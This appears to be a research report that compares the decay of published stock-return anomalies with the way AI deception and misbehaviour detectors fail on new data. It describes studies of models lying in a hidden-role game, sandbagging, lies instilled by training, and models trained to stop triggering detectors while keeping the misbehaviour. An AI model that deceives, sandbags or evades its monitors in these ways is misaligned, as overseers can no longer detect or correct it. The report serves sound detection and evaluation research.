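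The published predictors went on to return 0.53% a month and the mined ratios 0.51%. The result was similar when Chen and colleagues kept only ratios whose t-statistics were within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average returns were within 30%. When they mined only data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest groups of ratios all belonged to themes that appear in the academic literature, such as investment and share issues, and in many cases the papers were published decades later.

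Chen and colleagues also read the papers and sorted 199 predictors by the explanation each paper gave. The extra return was explained as a reward for taking risk for 36 predictors and as a result of investors' mistakes for 117. The papers did not clearly favour either explanation for the other 46. The risk-based predictors lost 71% of their returns after the original sample, compared with 42% for the rest, even though a reward for risk should last because investors have no reason to compete it away. The 29-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so it is only marginally significant, but the fall in risk-based returns is itself clearly significant.

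Mathematical rigour did not help either. Only 25 predictors had a formal model behind them, and those with the most elaborate models did worst on average. One such model explains why companies that own a lot of real estate should earn higher returns. The strategy based on that predictor earned 0.01% a month between 2005 and 2022. There were only six models of this type, so the trend is weak evidence that rigour does harm, but it does not support the belief that rigour helps.

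The source of the candidates mattered far more than the explanation. Chen and colleagues mined 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in ticker symbols, and those with t-statistics beyond 2 later returned about zero, even though this pool was only about a tenth the size of the other pool. They give two conditions for theory to reduce the later fall in returns. Among candidates with the same past return, those with a theory must have higher true returns, and those true returns must change less afterwards. Neither condition depends on the number of candidates.

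A "deception" label makes a find more credible only if, among features with the same measured AUROC, those with the label have a higher true AUROC on average than the rest. A team can check this by taking features with similar scores, with and without the label, and testing them on new transcripts.

The finance result applies most strongly to explanations that came after the find. Many of these researchers may have seen the returns first and looked for a reason later, as a detector team does when it reads the winning feature's label. A label fixed before any test is a different case, and its value depends on whether it is accurate.

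### "Deception" features in models that are lying

The other half of *The Secret Agenda* is relevant to accuracy. DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the minority side and wins by getting elected president. They gave each model an invented record of five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which other players demand to know which side the model is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

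All 38 models lied at least once, but the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The lowest rate DeLeeuw and colleagues report for an individual model is 2 lies in 10 trials, for Grok 3. They lost the records of some trials when a hosting service closed, and they give no confidence intervals because the samples are small.

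They then looked at features in Gemma Scope whose automatic labels relate to deception. One, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active during the lies. Others, including "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive during most of them. A team that chose its detector by label alone would probably have picked one of the inactive features.

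The labels may be wrong, or they may accurately describe features that respond to text about deception rather than to the model's own deception. A feature that is active on news stories about misinformation, for example, has no obvious reason to be active when a model lies in a game. If the labels are accurate, the second premise holds and the third fails. Testing the silent features on stories about betrayal would show which explanation is correct.

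The "secrecy" feature is not yet a detector either. It would also have to stay inactive when a player tells the truth, and the game produces few truthful cases because most of the stronger models lied in 90% to 100% of trials. The feature might just be responding to games with hidden roles. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, uses a similar game in which some players in the deceptive role say nothing false and some in the honest role say false things, so researchers can separate lying from playing a villain.

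### Good labels for an untrained network

Researchers usually check automatic labels by testing whether the labels predict when the feature is active. In one test, called fuzzing, a language model reads the label and texts with certain words marked, then judges whether the feature is active on the marked words. These judgements give an AUROC for the label, which is separate from the feature's AUROC as a detector.

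In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose learned weights had been replaced by random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell to about chance.

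A high score therefore shows that a label describes a feature's activity, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. The features themselves did differ, since those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores cannot show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models. They do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing.

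In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the feature library. In their three variants, either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near their random starting values throughout training. These libraries scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for normal libraries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features identify known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

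One of the variants is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to learn.

A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying for detectors of rare misbehaviour. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same holds for real libraries, a feature labelled "deception" is more likely to reflect a common topic than a rare act.

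### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found small regions of its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures many such regions, and the analysis did not correct for testing all of them.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for similar results in AI. They took BERT, an older language model, replaced all its weights with random numbers and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on reviews it had not seen.

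Despite the paper's title, that second result differs from the salmon result. A dead fish has no information about photographs, so the match was luck and would have vanished in a second scan. A random network's activations, however, depend on its input text. Suppose the network gives every word a fixed random vector. Averaging the vectors over a review gives E·c, where the columns of E are the vectors and c lists how often each word occurs. A probe with weights w then computes w·E·c, which is a weighted word count. If "awful" is more common in negative reviews, some choice of w will use that difference to separate negative reviews from positive ones, and it will keep working on new reviews.

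Later layers scramble this information without destroying it. In the simplest case, described by Heap and colleagues, the input x is a combination Dz of a few active concepts z, and multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The same concepts are active and only their directions have changed, so a sparse autoencoder can find them again. In small simulations, random networks with more than one layer preserved this structure and perhaps sharpened it.

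Méloux and colleagues use random networks as a control. They run the same analysis on the trained model and on randomised copies of it, then calculate a p-value as in the permutation test, with the randomised copies in place of shuffled labels.

With 20 random copies and 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. Only the middle layers beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech. The final layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat their random counterparts at predicting a place's location from its name, so some results do pass this control.

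But the test may reject too many real results when there are few random copies of the network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer fails at the 0.05 threshold if even one copy does as well as the trained network. Correcting for 12 layers with Bonferroni's method would require at least 239 copies. The sentiment results did move further ahead of the random copies in later layers.

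Random networks, shuffled labels and partly random libraries answer different questions about a detector.

| What the team randomises | What stays the same | What it means if the control scores as well |
|---|---|---|
| The labels on the transcripts | Model, library and transcripts | Luck can explain the find |
| The model's weights | Transcripts and labels | The wording of the transcripts is enough to separate them |
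| The library's directions | Model, transcripts and labels | Training the library added little |

The random-network control would expose a detector that merely counts words, but shuffling labels would not, because the words are correlated with the labels. Enkhbayar's knockoff search, which also used film reviews, lacks a random-network control, so some of its 129 features may reflect little more than vocabulary.

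To apply the control to a misbehaviour detector, a team would feed the trained model's transcripts to a randomised copy, train a new library on the copy's activations and repeat the whole search. The transcripts must come from the trained model because the copy produces gibberish. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each library, so 20 random copies of a similar model would take about ten days. Training an ordinary text classifier on the same transcripts checks much the same thing with less computation.

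A detector that fails this control could still be useful, but it would add little to what a text classifier offers. People usually look inside a model to catch misbehaviour that does not show in its text.

### Association and intervention

Even a feature that passes all these controls may play no part in producing the misbehaviour. A search measures association, or whether the feature is more active when the model misbehaves. Steering the feature, or ablating it by setting its activity to zero, measures how changing it affects the output.

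Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that an activation's scores on natural texts do not in general determine how changing it would affect the model's output. In one of their examples, a model has two activations that are equal on every natural text, but its output depends only on the second. Both predict the output perfectly on those texts, but only changing the second affects it. No score based on natural texts can tell the two activations apart, however many texts are used, because they never differ on those texts.

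Someone with access to the model's weights can do better by using gradients. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention as

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where H stands for the activations, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and the gradient ∇F(H) gives the change in the output F for a small change in each activation. The estimate takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt.

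The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. In one test, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the search's top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Among ablations that had any effect, the gradients correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe relating the feature's activity to the output was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe's score can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token of the prompt. In three of the four models, about 30% to 37% of the ablated features had an estimated effect where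 the probe predicted practically none, nearly always because the feature was never active at that token. Probes that read more of the prompt avoided most of this problem but still exaggerated the effects overall.

None of the tasks involved misbehaviour, and the gap might be smaller or larger in a search for deception features. The proof does not depend on the task, though. Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates, as long as claims about an intervention are based on evidence from that intervention.

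### Whether a detector needs a causal feature

A feature only needs to be associated with lying to detect it, just as a thermometer detects a fever without causing it. A feature that becomes active only after a model has lied could be an excellent lie detector even if ablating it changed nothing, so a failed steering experiment is weak evidence against a detector. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of them stopped the model from lying in the game, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. This is evidence against using those features to prevent lies. The evidence against using them as detectors is that similar features in Gemma did not activate while the model lied.

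Causal evidence is not sufficient either, because a feature that produces deception when steered may not be active every time the model deceives. Méloux and colleagues cite work on a "hydra effect", in which a network behaves the same after researchers remove a component that seemed essential, because other components can do the same job.

The best reason to prefer a causal feature is that the model may change. In the example with two equal activations, a detector that reads the first works only while the two stay equal. Further training could make them differ without changing the model's behaviour, and the detector would then stop working with no visible sign. If developers train a model to avoid setting off the alarm, a feature with no role in the misbehaviour is also the easiest to suppress. Suppressing a feature that the deception depends on would at least disrupt the deception, unless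 another component takes over.

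## Why performance falls after discovery

A detector that scores an AUROC of 0.90 when a team finds it may score only 0.70 a year later. Selection luck can explain part of the fall, but the users, the tasks and the model may also have changed by then. Stock-market anomalies also tend to weaken after researchers report them. Economists have tried to work out why, mostly by looking at when the weakening happens.

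### Ninety-seven predictors before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they formed long-short portfolios from the top and bottom fifths of stocks. They then split each predictor's history into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
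|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

Their main estimates come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own past:

R = α + β₁S + β₂P + e

R is the predictor's return in a given month and α is its average return in the original sample. S equals 1 in the months between the end of the sample and publication, and P equals 1 after publication. The estimates are −0.150 percentage points for β₁ and −0.337 for β₂. Dividing them by 0.582 gives falls of 26% and 58%. (The averages in the table imply 31% and 55%, because the table gives every predictor equal weight and the regression does not.)

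Luck in choosing a predictor affects only the data the researchers used, so it disappears when the sample ends. If luck explained everything, both coefficients would be −0.582. Returns between the end of the sample and publication should reflect the full effect of luck, but they may also reflect some reaction from investors. The average paper appeared online as a draft about a year before the journal printed it, and trading in the relevant stocks had already increased by then. Trading on a predictor reduces its return, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper bound on the effect of data mining. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from its publication and traded on it.

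Both figures are imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann put the standard error of the 26% at around 10 points, so luck could account for anything from almost nothing to 46% of the original returns. McLean and Pontiff's standard error is about 13 points (0.077 on an estimate of 0.150). They report a p-value of 0.024 for the 32-point difference between the two falls, which implies a standard error of about 14 points. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. The 2013 draft covered 82 predictors and reported falls of only about 10% and 35%, and the 10% fall was not significantly different from zero.

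If luck caused the 26% fall, returns should have been lower from the first month after the sample. Instead, they stayed about the same as in the sample for the first 12 months and dropped only later. This suggests that luck played a small part, but the evidence is weak because 12 months of returns give an imprecise estimate. Scaling up the standard error for 56 months gives roughly 0.17 percentage points for 12 months, which is larger than the fall itself.

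The best evidence that investors reacted to publication is a change in which predictors' returns move together. Before publication, a predictor's returns rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors and are unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, the pattern reverses, as one would expect if the same investors had started trading on all the published predictors.

### Publication or better technology

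Over the same decades, trading became cheaper and company data became much easier to obtain, so anomalies might have weakened even if nobody had published them, as Chen and Dim's mined strategies did after 2004.

McLean and Pontiff tested this by subtracting the average return of all the predictors in each month, which removes any change that affects them all equally. Returns still fell by 53% after publication. However, the adjustment cannot fully remove a change that affects some predictors more than others, and *The Effect of New Information Technologies on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Hirshleifer and Ma, 2024) found such a change.

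Between 1993 and 1996, American companies moved in ten waves from paper filings to EDGAR, an online database. Hirshleifer and Ma compared companies that had already moved with companies that had not. Investors could read the same academic papers about both groups, so publication cannot explain a difference between them. Anomalies based on company accounts weakened by an estimated 0.41% a month among the companies that had moved. Anomalies such as momentum, which investors could already calculate from share prices, barely changed. A later switch to machine-readable accounts had a similar effect of 0.45% a month.

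*What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) finds that anomalies weakened mainly when trading suddenly became easier, as it did in 2001 when American exchanges began to quote prices in decimals instead of fractions. It attributes a smaller part of the decline to publication. *Zeroing in on the expected returns of anomalies* also finds that the period matters, with returns falling by about 50% after publication, but by 72% when it counts only the months after 2005.

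Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, separate the effect of the period from that of the stocks traded. They give the median monthly return of about 200 published anomalies in four cases:

| | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Neither change alone removes the return, but together they remove about 85% of it. For larger stocks after 2005, the t-statistics of the anomalies have a variance of 1.09, so under the shrinkage formula, only about 8% of each return counts as real. Chen and Welch think that investors traded the anomalies away, helped by both publication and technology, and do not conclude that the anomalies were false to begin with. Their table does not separate the effect of publication from that of technology.

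Trading in response to a paper cannot explain weak returns in data from before its original sample, since the paper did not yet exist. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts in which anomalies were also much weaker in those earlier decades. Some economists take this as evidence of data snooping. Chen and Zimmermann attribute it to different market conditions, because their shrinkage estimates suggest that luck had at most a small effect.

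Chen and Zimmermann also use the speed of the decline to separate luck from real changes in returns. Three years after the original sample ended, average returns over the previous three years were 25% lower than in the sample. They were 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. A portfolio's return in one month is almost no help in predicting its return three months later, so a lucky streak should end within months rather than fade over a decade. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50% fall to luck and the other 38 to real changes in returns. They could not have worked this out from the size of the fall alone. As *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out, chance, trading costs, a different mix of stocks and competition among investors can all produce similar declines.

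### Which strategies lose the most

In McLean and Pontiff's data, predictors with higher original returns fell further in absolute terms. Both luck and investors' reaction could explain this, because luck inflates the highest scores most and investors prefer the most profitable strategies. But the fall after publication was close to 55% of the original return at every level of return. Predictors concentrated in risky or hard-to-trade stocks kept higher returns after publication, as one would expect if trading costs limited the reaction. However, they also had higher returns before publication, and only one of six measures of trading difficulty was significantly related to the size of the fall.

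Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for warning signs visible before publication. They rebuilt 72 strategies, dropped the 12 with the weakest results in the original samples, and found that Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average after publication. They then tested whether a strategy's characteristics predicted what share of its Sharpe ratio it kept.

The year of publication was the best predictor of how much a strategy's Sharpe ratio fell, and explained about 30% of the differences between strategies. Each later year of publication added about five percentage points to the fall. Falck and colleagues see this as compatible with both overfitting and faster reaction by investors. It also fits the technology explanation, because the returns after publication for a strategy published in 2008 all come from the modern market.

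Strategies also lost more performance if their formula used more than two operations or if their original results depended on a few observations. Falck and colleagues measured this dependence by removing the 0.1% of observations that had contributed most each month and recalculating the Sharpe ratio. A t-statistic below 3 in the original sample did not significantly predict a larger loss.

Falck and colleagues conclude that overfitting explains more of the differences than reaction does. But their tables cover 13 characteristics and about 60 strategies, so their analysis is itself a small search. After a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests, the year of publication remains highly significant. Dependence on a few observations is borderline, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.054, and the other 11 characteristics are not significant.

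A detector team could run a similar check by removing the scenarios that help a feature most and measuring how far its AUROC falls. Removing single transcripts would reveal less, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. One extreme score therefore cannot dominate it the way one extreme return can dominate an average.

### Three causes with different timing

The finance studies suggest three causes, which take effect at different times. The detector column in the table and everything about detectors in the rest of this section are this report's own reasoning. The next section covers measured results for detectors.

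| Cause | When performance falls | Anomalies | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | All at once, on the first fresh sample | The lucky part of the original return | The lucky part of the score on the evaluation set |
| Change of population | Gradually or at a break, whether or not anyone knows of the discovery | Electronic filing, cheaper trading | New tasks, users or languages, or a model update that shifts the activations |
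| Reaction to the discovery | After the discovery becomes known | Investors trading on published research | Training that makes use of the detector's signal |

Training that makes use of a detector's signal can teach a model to avoid triggering the detector without giving up the misbehaviour.

When returns fall after a discovery, economists cannot easily separate selection luck from changes in the market or investors' reactions, because both may have occurred by the time there are new returns to test. A team that finds a misbehaviour detector can draw a fresh sample the same day, from the same source and the same model. Nothing has had time to change, so any fall in performance beyond ordinary sampling error is due to selection luck.

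### Splitting a fall from 0.90 to 0.70

To measure the parts separately, a team needs three kinds of new data:

1. A fresh sample from the original source, run on the original model. It should contain new scenarios, since new transcripts from the old scenarios would repeat much of the same luck.
2. A sample from a new source, such as real users or another language, also run on the original model.
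3. Both of these tests repeated on the next version of the model.

Suppose that a detector scored 0.90 in the search and now scores 0.70 on data from a new source with the next version of the model. These numbers and the ones below are invented. The team has kept the feature and the pooling rule fixed, and its tests give these AUROCs:

| | Original model | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Original source, new scenarios | 0.84 | 0.80 |
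| New source | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Selection luck accounts for the fall from 0.90 to 0.84, or 0.06. The other 0.14 comes from the new source and the new version, but the amount due to each depends on the order in which the team counts them. If it changes the source first, the source costs 0.07 and the version another 0.07. If it changes the version first, the version costs 0.04 and the source 0.10. Chen and Welch's table has the same property, since leaving out the smallest stocks costs 0.22 points before 2005 and 0.12 after. One reasonable solution is to average the two orders:

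| Part of the fall | AUROC lost |
|---|---|
| Selection luck | 0.06 |
| New source | 0.085 |
| New model version | 0.055 |
| Total | 0.20 |

A team with only the first and last scores might have blamed overfitting for the whole drop and collected more data from the original source, which would have addressed less than a third of the drop.

The part due to the new source can include both a real change of population and a confound, such as a difference in length between misbehaving and normal transcripts. Matching the lengths in a sample from the original source would show how much of the 0.085 comes from this confound.

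A team can measure the part of the drop due to the new model version in two ways. It can run the new model on the stored transcripts to see whether the same text still produces the same feature strengths. Or it can give the model the original prompts and let it write new responses, which also picks up any change in how the model misbehaves. If the detector still works on the stored transcripts but not on the new responses, the activations have probably not shifted much, and the misbehaviour itself may look different.

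If the new version's training used the detector's signal, the 0.055 fall could include a reaction to the detector as well as the ordinary effect of an update. Comparing it with the fall in a second detector for the same misbehaviour, one not used in training, can help separate the two, much like McLean and Pontiff's comparison of published and unpublished predictors. A similar fall in both would suggest that the update was responsible, while a much larger fall in the first would suggest a reaction. The comparison is imperfect because an update can affect two features differently and a reaction to one detector can weaken another.

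Small samples make these estimates rough. With 200 independent transcripts in each group for each of the four tests, the luck estimate of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.02. The source and version estimates each have a standard error of about 0.023, so the team could not say which mattered more. With 1,000 transcripts in each group, those two standard errors would fall to about 0.01. Unlike McLean and Pontiff, who had to average over 97 predictors, a team can reach this precision for a single detector by collecting more transcripts.

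A detector can also become unusable while its AUROC stays the same. In the eight-transcript example at the start of the report, the normal transcripts scored 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a threshold of 5.5 produced no false alarms. If a model update added 2 to every score, the order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.875. But two of the four normal transcripts would score above 5.5, a false positive rate of 50%. The team should therefore also compare alarm rates at the original threshold in each of the four tests.

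## How detectors built from model internals have done on new data

Published tests of detectors rarely separate the effects of luck, source and model version as clearly as that invented example. Most train a detector on one set of examples and report its score on another, so what a low score means depends on how the two sets differ.

Most of the detectors in these tests are linear probes rather than single features. A linear probe multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

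score = w · x + b

The weights w are learned from labelled examples of the behaviour, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. Two teams that compared the methods in 2025 expected features to do better on new data, because a detector that uses a handful of features should fit fewer accidental patterns than one with thousands of adjustable weights.

### SAE features against linear probes

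Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with probes trained directly on model activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page, and one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each task had up to 1,024 training examples and an average of 1,945 test examples. Each SAE probe was a classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

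To avoid data snooping, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and only then recorded its AUROC on the test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods to choose from, and then with SAE probes added. An SAE probe won the validation round in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also found no benefit when training data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. (Two earlier choices pull in opposite directions. They used the layer where the ordinary methods did best, which favours those methods, but they chose among libraries by average test score, which favours the SAEs.)

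This finding contradicts Bricken and colleagues, who found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting prompts about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the advantage came from comparing against a weak baseline. When they took each feature's maximum over all the tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had done, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

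The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on new English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify English.

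Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their new test set took prompts from different collections and included two jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. The linear probe scored 1.0 on fresh prompts from the original collections and 0.999 on the new set. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features were also almost perfect on the original collections, but clearly worse on the new set. Single features were generally weaker, though the best one from a library retrained on chat data sometimes came close to the linear probe.

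Part of the reason is that an SAE does not reproduce the activations exactly. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.0018 on fresh prompts from the original collections, but by 0.048 on the new set. A team that tested only on prompts from the original collections would hardly have noticed the loss.

The features did help to find a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe scored 0.999 on data that the SAE had helped to clean. They concluded that SAEs were still useful for inspecting data but made further research on them a lower priority.

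Written explanations of activations can also lose information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a system in which one model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The task was to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. In both models tested, a linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information.

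Results from 2026 have not reversed the earlier findings, although the gap between the two methods is smaller when both do badly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes for Gemma-2-27B on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression, first on the raw activations and then on a library of 131,072 features.

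| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The user's gender, a secret instilled by training | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used way to train a deception probe. They pair simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on behaviour quite different from its training data, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on tests (sandbagging).

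Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and tested the resulting probe on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, but the usual probe had learned the wrong direction for most of the datasets.

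Natarajan and colleagues then tried other training instructions. The choice of instruction explained about 71% of the variation in AUROC among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. A single alternative, chosen on validation data, raised the original average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 instructions separately for each dataset raised the original average by 0.108, to 0.797. Because that choice used the test scores, they present 0.797 as a ceiling.

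Some of the ceiling is luck. With 500 transcripts in each group, picking the best of 23 equally good probes would raise the score by up to about 0.035 by chance. (The calculations in this section are this report's own.) On each of the ten datasets, at least one of the 23 beat the usual instruction. This is unsurprising, because it would happen about 65% of the time if the usual instruction were just another draw from the same pool. But luck cannot explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, which came from an instruction about dishonesty under pressure.

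Careful selection may be able to achieve more than the smaller gain. Natarajan and colleagues chose the alternative instruction using 25 honest and 25 deceptive transcripts from each of three datasets. For a probe that does no better than chance, the average of three AUROCs from samples this small has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is larger than the 0.032 improvement. With a larger validation set, they might have picked a better instruction.

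Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that generalize to new data. They trained a probe on roleplayed deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 on the model's reports about its trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

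They then split the roleplay activations into principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They used some labelled examples from each new dataset to search for a small group of components on which a roleplay-trained probe would work there, and tested it on the remaining examples. AUROC rose to 0.929 on trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Keeping the same number of the largest components instead raised AUROC much less on these two datasets. The original probe therefore did poorly partly because it relied on surface features of the roleplay data, and not only because it had too many adjustable weights.

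Labels helped in Yoo and Skapars's study, where a language model described each component from its roleplay examples and rated how well it should generalise. The 19 components with the highest rating gave an AUROC of 0.881 on trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, without using any data from the new sets. The language model wrote these descriptions before the test, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues read their labels after ranking their features.

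A probe can also do worse than guessing, as the 0.35 in the last row of the table above shows. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports an even lower score of 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.1, and an earlier study found 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B. The same reversal in different models is unlikely to be luck. *Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the models represent this kind of lie in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. A simpler explanation would be that the probe gives low scores to denials of knowledge, whether true or false, which would produce the same result because all the lies in that set are such denials. A team that reversed the probe's sign after seeing the 0.13 could report 0.87, but the reversed probe would fail on ordinary fabrications.

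New combinations of familiar concepts may cause some of these failures. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses artificial data, y = Az, in which each activation vector y mixes a few active concepts z, and there are more concepts than dimensions. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data. Concepts that share dimensions interfere with one another, and a probe learns to cancel only the interference in its training data.

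### How much of the fall is luck

Researchers need to score a detector on fresh examples from both the original source and a new one to distinguish luck from a confound or a change of population. Scoring a detector trained on the new source also helps, because it shows whether the model's internals contain the information needed to detect misbehaviour there.

| Detector | Fresh examples, original source | New source | Detector trained on the new source |
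|---|---|---|---|
| "Living room" feature, Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.64 | – |
| Harmful-intent probe, Smith and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.999 | – |
| Usual deception probe, Natarajan and colleagues | – | 0.689 on average | At least 0.993 on nine of ten sets |
| Roleplay deception probe, Yoo and Skapars | – | 0.61 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.95 |

Both detectors in the first two rows did nearly perfectly on fresh examples, so luck had almost no part in either result, and the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.64 came from the change of language. In the last two rows, luck in fitting the probe could account for some of the gap, but Yoo and Skapars's test with the largest components suggests that reliance on surface features matters more.

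Selection luck can still distort feature searches when there are few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had about 500 training examples in each class, enough to keep the effect of luck small even with a million features. A search for rare misbehaviour may have only 20, so these studies provide little evidence about how well features chosen in such small searches work on new data.

### Lies learned in training

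Researchers usually get a model to lie by telling it to. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether detectors also work on lies that a model has learned to tell (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret, such as deliberately doing badly at maths in English, and to deny it when asked.

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies in the original Qwen models, the probes and the classifier had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies that models had been trained to tell, those scores fell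 to between 0.50 and 0.65. The chain-of-thought reader scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm that each model knew its secret.

That check addresses a weakness in earlier tests. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat it automatically. A lie detector would then be right not to flag the statement, but the test would count this as a miss. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models in seven earlier collections believed the opposite of what they said. They also found wrong labels in the tests on hazardous topics that *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses, so some of the poor scores on those tests may be due to labelling errors as well as the probes.

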